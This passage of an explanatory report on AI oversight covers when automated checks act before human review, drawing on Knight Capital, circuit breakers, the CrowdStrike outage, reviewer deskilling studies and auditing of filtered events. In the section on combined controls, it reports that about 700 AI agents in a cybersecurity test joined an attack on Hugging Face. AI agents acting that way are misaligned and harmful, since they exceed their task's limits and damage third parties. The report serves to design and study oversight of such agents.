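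| **Nobody can undo the damage** | Hold it for a person | Forbid it in advance |

An agent's edits to files under version control can take effect at once, because a programmer can reverse them the next day. A published software package is hard to withdraw, but publication can usually wait an hour, so it makes sense to hold it for review. If a program suddenly starts overwriting shared files that have backups, software should stop it, and a person can restart it if the activity was legitimate. An order for more shares than a firm can pay for becomes binding as soon as another trader accepts it, perhaps within milliseconds, so the firm has to block it beforehand.

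People still make decisions in the right-hand column, either before the event, by writing a rule, or after it, by restoring what the software stopped.

For events that software could stop, let p be the chance that the event is harmful, D the extra damage it would do before a person decides, and W the cost of stopping a harmless event for the same time. Stopping first is worthwhile when

p × D > (1 − p) × W, or p > W/(W + D)

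When D is much larger than W, software should act on weak evidence. If D and W both grow steadily with time, a slower reviewer increases both but doesn't change how much evidence the software should need before acting. If the damage accelerates, as when an intruder spreads from one machine to many, the software should act on weaker evidence when the reviewer is slower.

People can easily overestimate how much they can undo. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and its backups. A backup that an agent can delete doesn't make its actions reversible. Small events can also add up to an irreversible loss, as happened to a US stockbroker in 2012.

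### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US markets regulator, sets out how its order-sending system failed:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature.
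2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for each one, however many shares Knight had already traded.

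Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not stop orders, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit that Knight had not connected to any automatic control. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

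The staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

A fixed rule comparing orders received with orders sent could have caught the fault almost immediately, since a few hundred were going in and millions were coming out. The SEC notes that Knight had no such control. But it also says that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. A person had several days to make that check before August 1, and after 9:30 that day there was hardly time to do anything except shut the system down.

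### What a broker must check before sending an order

Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described it as the first enforcement action under its market access rule, which it had adopted in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that:

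- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates, whether the problem appears in a single order or over a short period;
- stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a few exceptions.

The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

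US law requires automated checks to come before human judgment if any electronic system helps to carry out a trade, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A person may do the checking instead only if the whole trade is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone and writes it on paper.

The limits themselves depend on human judgment. The same guidance says choosing a dollar amount takes "reasonable business judgment", based on factors such as a customer's finances and trading patterns. The broker should be able to explain why it chose the figure and how it keeps it up to date.

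People can also still judge some orders before they go through. The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until a person decides whether to release it. FINRA recommends that staff record their reasons for each release and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

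Limits can be badly set or incomplete. FINRA still finds firms with thresholds that make no sense for their business, and firms that exempt certain types of order. Knight, for example, capped how far an order's price could stray from the market, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212.

FINRA also criticizes firms that run several separate controls without considering their combined effect. Oversight of AI agents has the same weakness if it covers only individual actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It would probably have been hard to contain the attack by reviewing single actions. A limit on total connections or new accounts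 doesn't depend on recognizing any one action as part of an attack.

### Halting a market to buy time

US exchanges automatically stop trading when the whole market falls sharply. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. These halts, called circuit breakers, took effect four times in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread. On March 16, the index had fallen 7% within one second of the market opening.

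The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) contains an accidental comparison of automatic and manual trading halts. Software halted trading in more than 9,000 stocks, while CME, which runs a large futures market, halted related contracts by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. CME's staff were already on the call and had no decision to make, but the halt still took about a minute each time. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

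An automatic 15-minute halt gives investors "time to absorb information", as the president of the New York Stock Exchange put it in IFLR's *PRIMER*. Traders can cancel orders and place new ones at many exchanges during the halt, while staff from exchanges and regulators stay on a call. Trading then restarts automatically on a timer, through an auction in which investors' new orders set the price.

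Individual stocks have a quicker version. According to IFLR, if a stock reaches the edge of its permitted price range and trading can't resume within that range in 15 seconds, trading in the stock halts for five minutes. Most brief glitches can therefore pass without a long interruption.

It is less certain whether the pauses calm people. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, without causing harm, but its members came from the exchanges that run the system and from firms that trade on them. The index also fell further after each of the four halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study of the same events, found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed. But it found more buying of the hardest-hit stocks, and concluded that the halts helped stabilize the market overall.

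Setting the trigger took decades of trial and error. In 1988 the first trigger was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12%. Exchanges raised it to 350 points in 1997, but share prices had risen so much that the first halt, that October, came after a fall of only 4.5%. SEC staff found that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges switched to percentages and set the first trigger at 10%, which was too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the index dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes. The trigger has been 7% since 2012.

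An organization that limits its agents to a fixed number of actions an hour should expect the same problem. As normal activity grows, the limit will begin to block ordinary work unless someone raises it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Automation that acts immediately can also cause an emergency. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can block malicious programs as they start. The company regularly sends out new detection rules to help the software respond to new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty set of rules, and computers that received them began to crash.

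CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules and the ones used in testing accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never needed to read it. When one of the new rules required a specific value, the software tried to read the missing input and Windows crashed.

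An automated validator had passed the new rules after comparing them with the definition, which specified 21 inputs, rather than with the inputs the machines supplied. The validator and the rules both relied on that wrong number, so running the check again would have given the same result. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" among the reasons for releasing the update. Earlier successful releases had added to that trust, although none had tested the 21st input.

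CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's estimate in Doan and Day (2024), *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and the number of Windows machines running the software took about ten days to return to roughly 99% of its earlier level.

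#### How staged release limits the harm

In a staged release, a small group of machines receives a change first. If they keep working for a set time, a larger group receives it, and so on. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 0.1% of the affected machines and waited for reports, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a share q of machines and the group contains n machines chosen at random, then

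chance that at least one shows the fault = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A fault that crashes every machine shows up in a group of any size, but a fault that affects one machine in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 machines and a 99% chance among 5,000.

Staging also delays protection. With four stages an hour apart, the last customers wait three hours for a new detection rule, which could matter during a fast-moving attack. But the July update was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike already staged its main software releases. After the outage, it began staging detection rules too and gave customers more control over when they receive those rules.

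Staging works only if the change gets real use at each stage. Knight had also installed its code on a few servers at a time, over several days, but the first orders that used it arrived on August 1, when all the servers went live together. Staging also does little to catch harm that takes longer to appear than the wait between stages. The SolarWinds backdoor could lie dormant for two weeks, so it would have gone undetected through a release with stages an hour or a day apart.

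### Isolating a machine before an analyst looks

Many security tools can automatically isolate a computer by cutting all its network connections except the one to the security team. This stops an intruder from using the computer to reach other machines. An analyst investigates afterward and reconnects the computer if the alarm was false.

A SOC can work out when this is worthwhile from the earlier formula. Suppose an intruder would do $20,000 of extra damage before an analyst responds. The cost of a wrongful isolation depends on the machine:

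| | Cost of wrongful isolation | Isolate automatically if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Office laptop** | $200 | 1% |
| **Server that takes customers' orders** | $50,000 | 71% |

In the earlier example, a filter flagged 109 of 10,000 events, and about one in 12 of those flagged was harmful. If each flagged event came from a different laptop, isolating all 109 laptops would needlessly disrupt about 100 people, at a cost of $20,000, but would prevent about $190,000 of damage. The policy would save money even though more than 90% of the isolations would be wrong. For the servers, the same alarms would be far too weak to justify automatic isolation, and the SOC should wake an analyst instead.

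A rate of wrongful isolation therefore means little without knowing how much harm each mistake does. The figures above also apply only if mistakes happen one at a time. A faulty detection rule could isolate thousands of computers at once, including those the staff need to fix the problem. CrowdStrike lists sudden surges of false alarms among the failures that staged release is meant to contain. A SOC can also cap how many machines its software may isolate in an hour and require a person's approval to exceed the cap. The cap also helps against attackers, who could learn what triggers isolation and set it off on purpose to take an organization offline.

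Distrust of automatic action has costs of its own, as in the Target breach, where staff had switched off the automatic deletion of malware.

### When the check is unavailable

Automated checks can crash, lose their data or time out. A system that fails open then lets events through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks them until the check works again.

Failing closed, which blocks actions while a check is down, makes sense when the harm would be permanent and waiting would do little harm. After a market-wide halt, for example, an exchange does not resume trading in a stock until it has received the stock's new price limits, according to the MWCB Working Group. Failing open, which lets actions through, makes sense when stopping would do more harm than a short gap in the checks, as it might for a filter on messages to an emergency service. But attackers may try to disable a check that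 fails open, so the gap may do more harm than the usual share of bad events suggests.

CrowdStrike's customers suffered the drawbacks of failing closed without having chosen it. The company had designed its software to handle faulty rules gracefully, but this error crashed the whole computer, including everything the software was meant to protect.

The filter was there because people couldn't keep up, so sending them everything during an outage wouldn't avoid the choice between failing closed and failing open. The three reviewers in the earlier example could read only 360 of the 6,000 agent actions an hour, and the rest would have to wait or go through unread. The organization could make that choice separately for each kind of action, for instance by letting agents continue to read files while holding every deletion.

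A backup source of data can prevent some outages. FINRA suggests that if a price check can't get the best current quote, it could use the last sale or the previous day's closing price. The system that triggers market-wide halts reads three separate feeds of the share index and can switch between them.

None of this helps if nobody detects the failure. Knight's monitoring tool kept running on the morning of August 1 but showed late and inaccurate figures. A check should therefore record when its data arrived, and the system should treat a check that used stale data as if it had not run.

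## How reviewers lose skill when checks do the routine work

When an automated check fails, the usual plan is to fall back on people, which works only if they can still do what the check was doing for them. Studies in medicine, aviation and programming give some reason to doubt that they can, though this evidence is weaker than the warnings based on it suggest. There is almost no evidence from security operations centers.

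### Three problems that look alike

A reviewer who misses an attack while working with an automated check may have any of three problems, which Gan and Gan take care to separate:

| Problem | What has gone wrong | What happens without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferring to the tool** | The reviewer could judge the case but accepts the tool's answer | Performance recovers at once |
| **Being out of touch** | The reviewer has the skill but hasn't followed the current situation | Performance recovers once the reviewer has caught up |
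| **Having lost the skill** | The reviewer can no longer recognize the problem | Performance stays poor until the reviewer retrains |

An organization can tell them apart by switching the tool off, giving reviewers time to catch up, and testing them on new cases. Most studies of automation bias don't include such a test. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts were much more likely to miss a threat after seeing the agent clear it, but they are very unlikely to have lost the ability to assess an email after one session with the agent.

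The remedies differ too. Hiding the check's verdict until the reviewer has answered may reduce deference, and a good handover helps a reviewer who has lost track of the situation, but neither restores a lost skill.

People who start their careers with the tool may never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling". It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people learn the tool's mistakes and treat them as correct.

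### Colonoscopies without the AI

The most cited field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some patients but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

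*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, sets out the main objections to the study. The patients examined before AI was introduced differed from those examined afterward, and it isn't clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It also had too few examinations to follow each doctor separately.

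Some of these objections are weaker than they sound. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But that number did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the main result. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change at all, so if doctors did get worse, they may have been missing mostly the less dangerous growths.

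Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
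|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Less experienced doctors (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant, but the result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

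Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the study measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore have come from a viewing habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. This would fit an earlier experiment, which found that people's eyes move less over the image when the AI is running.

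Timing can't explain everything, though. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a center that put AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors there also had continuing exposure to AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, the participants included no beginners, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

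Budzyń and his co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. They also raise a possibility that anyone testing an automated check should consider. If using AI makes people worse at working without it, a trial that compares the same people with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because part of the difference comes from that decline.

In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish result differently, as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding how to handle what they find. In this view, practising one part of a job less is harmless as long as the institution preserves whatever people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

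### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, taking the automation away piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with all the automatic flight controls off.

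The pilots' manual flying skills had lasted fairly well. When they flew by hand from the basic instruments, they kept to their assigned course on 47 of 48 occasions during arrival, although they controlled speed and altitude less precisely.

The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. None of them ever practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. When they had to navigate that way, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of more than 4,600 feet. They also had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out which step came next and recognizing failed instruments.

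This matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Pilots who had trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months kept their hand skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognize abnormal situations. Reviewers rely almost entirely on recall and recognition, so an analyst who still moves quickly through the alert console may seem better at judging alerts than they are.

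The 747 study tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group, so it can't show how good these pilots used to be or what made them worse. Its results also don't separate the three problems. The researchers secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, so pilots who missed a failure may have done so because they were waiting for a warning, not because they couldn't read the dials.

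Attention seems to be part of the explanation. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Those whose thoughts wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Supervising a machine can therefore provide some practice, but only for someone who follows what it is doing.

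### Learning a skill with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI does part of the work. They gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The group finished slightly sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that matters most to a reviewer. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix these themselves, which is probably how they learned.

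Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI, and were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better learners.

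The quiz came straight after the two tasks, so the experiment can't show what happens over a career. It also can't show people losing a skill, because the participants didn't have the skill beforehand. The result is still awkward for Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells a coding agent. Anthropic singles out the weakness in debugging as a particular concern. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, since people using an agent don't even have to think up questions.

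*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together other experiments, which give mixed results. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, an AI tutor that gave answers raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints caused no detectable drop. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation.

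Fan thinks the outcome may depend on who does the thinking, although none of these trials controlled that directly. If so, reviewers benefit from answering before they see the machine's verdict, because they practise judging the case and then get the verdict as feedback. Accuracy figures don't measure this benefit.

### Where the next senior analysts will come from

Junior analysts in security operations centers traditionally learn the job on the routine alerts that software now closes. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a test of language models on security incidents, identifies junior analysts' work, such as alert triage, as having the greatest potential for automation. Junior work in offensive security is also moving toward automation. In 2025, prototype agents could already match junior penetration testers, who break into systems with permission to find weaknesses, according to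 *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* by Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026).

No study seems to have measured whether analysts in heavily automated SOCs get worse at triage, or whether newcomers to them ever become good at it, so the only evidence is forecasts and opinions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that people may lose the path to becoming experts if software takes over junior roles completely. Some practitioners interviewed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) are more hopeful. One described a system that uses AI to write new training exercises and awards analysts badges for their skills, and another had given junior analysts an AI-searchable knowledge base. The university SOC that built its own AI assistant had no beginner analysts, so its experience doesn't show whether newcomers can still learn triage.

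The closest evidence on skill loss comes from early studies, cited by Fan, that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. Fewer junior jobs would mean fewer people in training, but the hiring figures don't measure how skilled those people become. The damage would also take years to appear, because a SOC that stops training juniors can hire experienced analysts from one that still does, until too few SOCs are training anyone.

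The experience newcomers miss probably depends on what the filter does. Harmful events are much more common in a flagged queue than in the full stream, so an analyst who reads only that queue gets far more practice per hour at recognizing attacks. But they miss the ordinary traffic that would teach them what is normal for their organization, and much of an analyst's value lies in recognizing when an alarming event has an innocent cause. A blocking filter instead removes the attacks from what analysts see. If the software also attaches a verdict to every alert, analysts may get little practice at judging either attacks or ordinary traffic.

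### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Nobody needs to be lazy or complacent for skills to run down. Gan and Gan show this with a model of an organization that checks its work with both software and people:

1. In each period, the organization decides how much practice and training to pay for.
2. Some of its people's existing skill fades, and new practice and training begin to count in the next period.
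3. The automated checker usually works but sometimes fails for a while.
4. The organization pays for all the harm from undetected errors. It knows that skills fade, and it chooses the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

The model measures evidence by the square of d′, the sensitivity index from signal detection theory. Squared sensitivities from independent sources add up:

d′² = 0.25 + skill + checker

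detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

The 0.25 represents what people can detect without special training. Φ is the inverse of the z used earlier and converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

These formulas show how much one extra unit of skill is worth. In the table, skill rises from 2 to 3, with a weaker checker worth 2.25 and a stronger one worth 16:

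| | Errors detected with skill of 2 | With skill of 3 | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Checker has failed** | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 points |
| **Weaker checker working** | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| **Stronger checker working** | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

With the stronger checker, reviewers' extra skill catches about one more error in 1,000 on an ordinary day. The skill is otherwise useful only if the checker fails, so an organization that weighs costs and benefits will invest less in it.

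Gan and Gan then calculate what the organization would do with each of three checkers, and what would happen if the checker failed after working for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill held | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Weakest** | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| **Middle** | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
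| **Strongest** | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Moving from the weakest checker to the strongest raises detection on ordinary days from 86.8% to 99.3%, but it lowers detection at the moment of failure from 75.0% to 21.5%. That is not far above the 12.6% that people with no special training would detect. Most of the gap closes within ten periods because the organization starts retraining at once.

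These figures come from a model, not measurements, so the direction of the effect is more persuasive than its size. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of forgetting and the strength of each checker for illustration, and a "period" could be a week or a year.

Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organization with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But during failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. That trade-off may be worthwhile if errors arrive at random, but not against an attacker who can cause a failure, or wait for one, and strike while reviewers are missing nearly four errors in five.

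Reviewers lose more skill when someone else bears part of the harm. With the middle checker, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it, and detects 23% of errors at the moment of failure instead of 50%.

The result depends on software and people being substitutes. Some tools turn up evidence that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could make expertise more valuable. In the model, software and people are always substitutes when reviewers are allowed to raise false alarms on more than about 2.3% of sound work. Under stricter limits, the relationship can reverse if the checker is weak.

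### Working out a reserve

Many organizations would say that they can retrain people if the checker fails. Gan and Gan use a short calculation to explain why that isn't enough. Suppose an organization needs a skill level of 1 to meet its detection target without the checker. People lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that begins when the checker fails starts to count four periods later. The organization has to get through four rounds of decisions on the skill it already has:

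| | At the failure | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Starting with 1** | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| **Starting with 1.372** | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

An organization that starts with exactly what it needs falls short after one period. To have 1 left in the fourth round, it needs

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

at the start, or 37% more than the target. In general,

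starting skill = required skill ÷ (share kept each period)^(periods before training counts − 1)

The reserve needed grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods to take effect, the organization would need a reserve of about 2.09, more than twice the target. It could hold less if trainees were already due to qualify, if outside help could arrive sooner, or if checking by hand during the failure kept people in practice.

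A detection target of this kind can cost more than a policy that only minimizes expected losses. In the model, ensuring that people could always catch at least half of errors when the checker fails adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organization already has enough skill. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15%. But the organization can set the target without estimating how often the checker will fail, and few organizations have seen enough failures to make that estimate.

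### Rules that require practice

US law already sets minimum levels of practice for nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. To fly passengers, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

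Minimums like these are easy to enforce because they count activity, but they don't show whether that activity keeps the needed skills sharp. A quiet shift in a control room counts as much as a difficult one, and three landings don't maintain a pilot's ability to navigate without the flight computer. The annual test and the rehearsed emergencies are closer to what an overseer needs because they check whether people can still handle rare events.

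Encouraging practice without requiring a minimum amount is weaker still. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well positioned to determine how often pilots were doing so.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check software or AI output. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the tool, take regular tests on cases with known answers (including planted errors), and return under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The detection target would determine how much they practiced. Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter is about a tenth of a full-time job, which gives some idea of how much staff time a serious minimum might take in a SOC.

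Analysts can practice on simulated cases instead of live ones. A review of medical training found that simulation with focused, repeated practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A SOC could replay old incidents with the verdicts removed. Simulated cases are most useful for rare attacks, which analysts may not see in a year of ordinary work. They are less suited to teaching the wide variety of harmless events, because someone has to devise and build each case.

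In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" periods, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without the tool. If the tool helps, AI-off periods in routine work mean that some patients go without it so that doctors can practise. Reviewers of AI agents can often avoid this problem by judging an event unaided first, then letting the automated check run before anything irreversible happens.

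### Skills an organization can let go

Not every skill is worth the effort of preserving. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They leave open whether generative AI will have the same effect, since it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

Gan and Gan accept that an organization can need only a small human reserve, or even none. A second automated check may take over when the first fails, or the organization may be able to postpone the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time. For example, a team whose code scanner is down can stop releasing software until it works again, so its reviewers don't need to be able to do the scanner's work.

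Each of these substitutes has to work under the conditions that caused the failure. A second check adds little if it relies on the same data as the first. CrowdStrike's validator, for example, used the same wrong number as the rules it was checking. Stopping work is easy for a release team, but not for a pilot in flight or a SOC during an attack. Tolerating more false alarms is another stopgap, if enough people are available to handle them.

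All of these responses begin when somebody notices that the checker has failed. A filter that starts clearing a new kind of attack triggers no outage alert, so no backup takes over and nobody stops work. Someone has to be able to look at a cleared event and see that it should not have been cleared.

Some filters also depend on human skill during normal operation. The system that closes alerts at Sophos learns from its analysts' decisions, so if the analysts lose their judgment, the system will get worse too.

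## Testing what the filter clears and keeping a human decision real

Nobody reviews the events a filter clears, so an organization has to check them separately to learn how many are harmful.

### Why a filter looks good in its own records

In the earlier stream of 10,000 events, 10 are harmful. On average, the filter flags 9.5 of them, and reviewers recognize 7.6 of those as harmful. The organization's records include only those 7.6 harmful events. Judged by those records, the filter has perfect recall because it flagged every confirmed harmful event. A filter that flagged only half of the harmful events would get the same score.

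This does more damage when developers use the records to train the next version. Ndichu and colleagues say that alert filters commonly learn from analysts' past decisions and that old labels may be out of date. But no analyst has made a decision about a cleared event. If developers leave cleared events out, the new filter learns only from events that the old one flagged. If they label cleared events harmless, 2.4 harmful events per 10,000 enter the training data with the wrong label, including 0.5 that the filter cleared and 1.9 that reviewers dismissed. If the missed events share a feature, such as an unusual attack technique, the new version may learn to treat it as a sign of safety. It would then clear more of these attacks, adding more wrong labels to the following version's training data.

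When a filter blocks something it should have allowed, the block itself hides the mistake. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so a model trained on the bank's past loans learns nothing about the people the bank wrongly turned away.

### What a random audit can show

Suppose auditors pick n cleared events at random, check them all and find nothing harmful. If a share x of cleared events is harmful, the chance of such a clean result is

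(1 − x)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of x that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that is

x ≈ 3/n

In the example, the filter clears 9,891 of every 10,000 events, which gives these limits:

| Cleared events audited, none harmful | Upper limit on harmful share | Missed harms still possible per 10,000 events | Audit time at 30 seconds each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 99 | 2.5 hours |
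| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 250 hours |

After auditors read 3,000 cleared events and find no harm, the team still can't rule out about 10 missed harms per 10,000 events, which is the rate in the stream before filtering. (If all 3,000 come from the same batch of 10,000, the limit is about eight, because the auditors have read almost a third of what the filter cleared.) The filter actually misses about one harmful event in every 20,000 it clears, so auditors would have to read about 20,000 events, on average, to find one.

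These limits also assume that auditors recognize every harmful event they read. If they recognize only 70%, the limit after 3,000 clean audits rises from 10 missed harms to 14. Auditors may recognize even fewer when harm is this rare.

Random audits are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If a faulty update causes the filter to clear a type of harmful event, and such events make up 1% of everything it clears, auditing 300 randomly selected cleared events has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random audits also provide training labels that don't depend on what the filter flagged.

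The EDPS raises two objections to sampling, and a larger sample only partly answers them. Auditors look at decisions that have already taken effect, so they may find the harm too late to prevent it. People whose cases fall outside the sample may also suffer an error that nobody notices.

### Looking where misses are more likely

One improvement, which the EDPS recommends, is to sample more heavily where the stakes are high or the system is unsure. Suppose 500 of the cleared events scored just below the filter's threshold. A team could read all 500, plus another 500 drawn at random from the remaining 9,391, in a little over eight hours. To estimate the total number of misses, it would count each harmful event in the random group about 19 times, because that group was drawn from about 19 times as many events (9,391/500).

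Reading borderline cases finds only the misses that scored close to the filter's threshold. An attacker who has learned what the filter treats as normal will score well below it. Choosing cases by their possible damage avoids this problem. For example, reviewers can check every cleared deletion from a live database, whatever its score.

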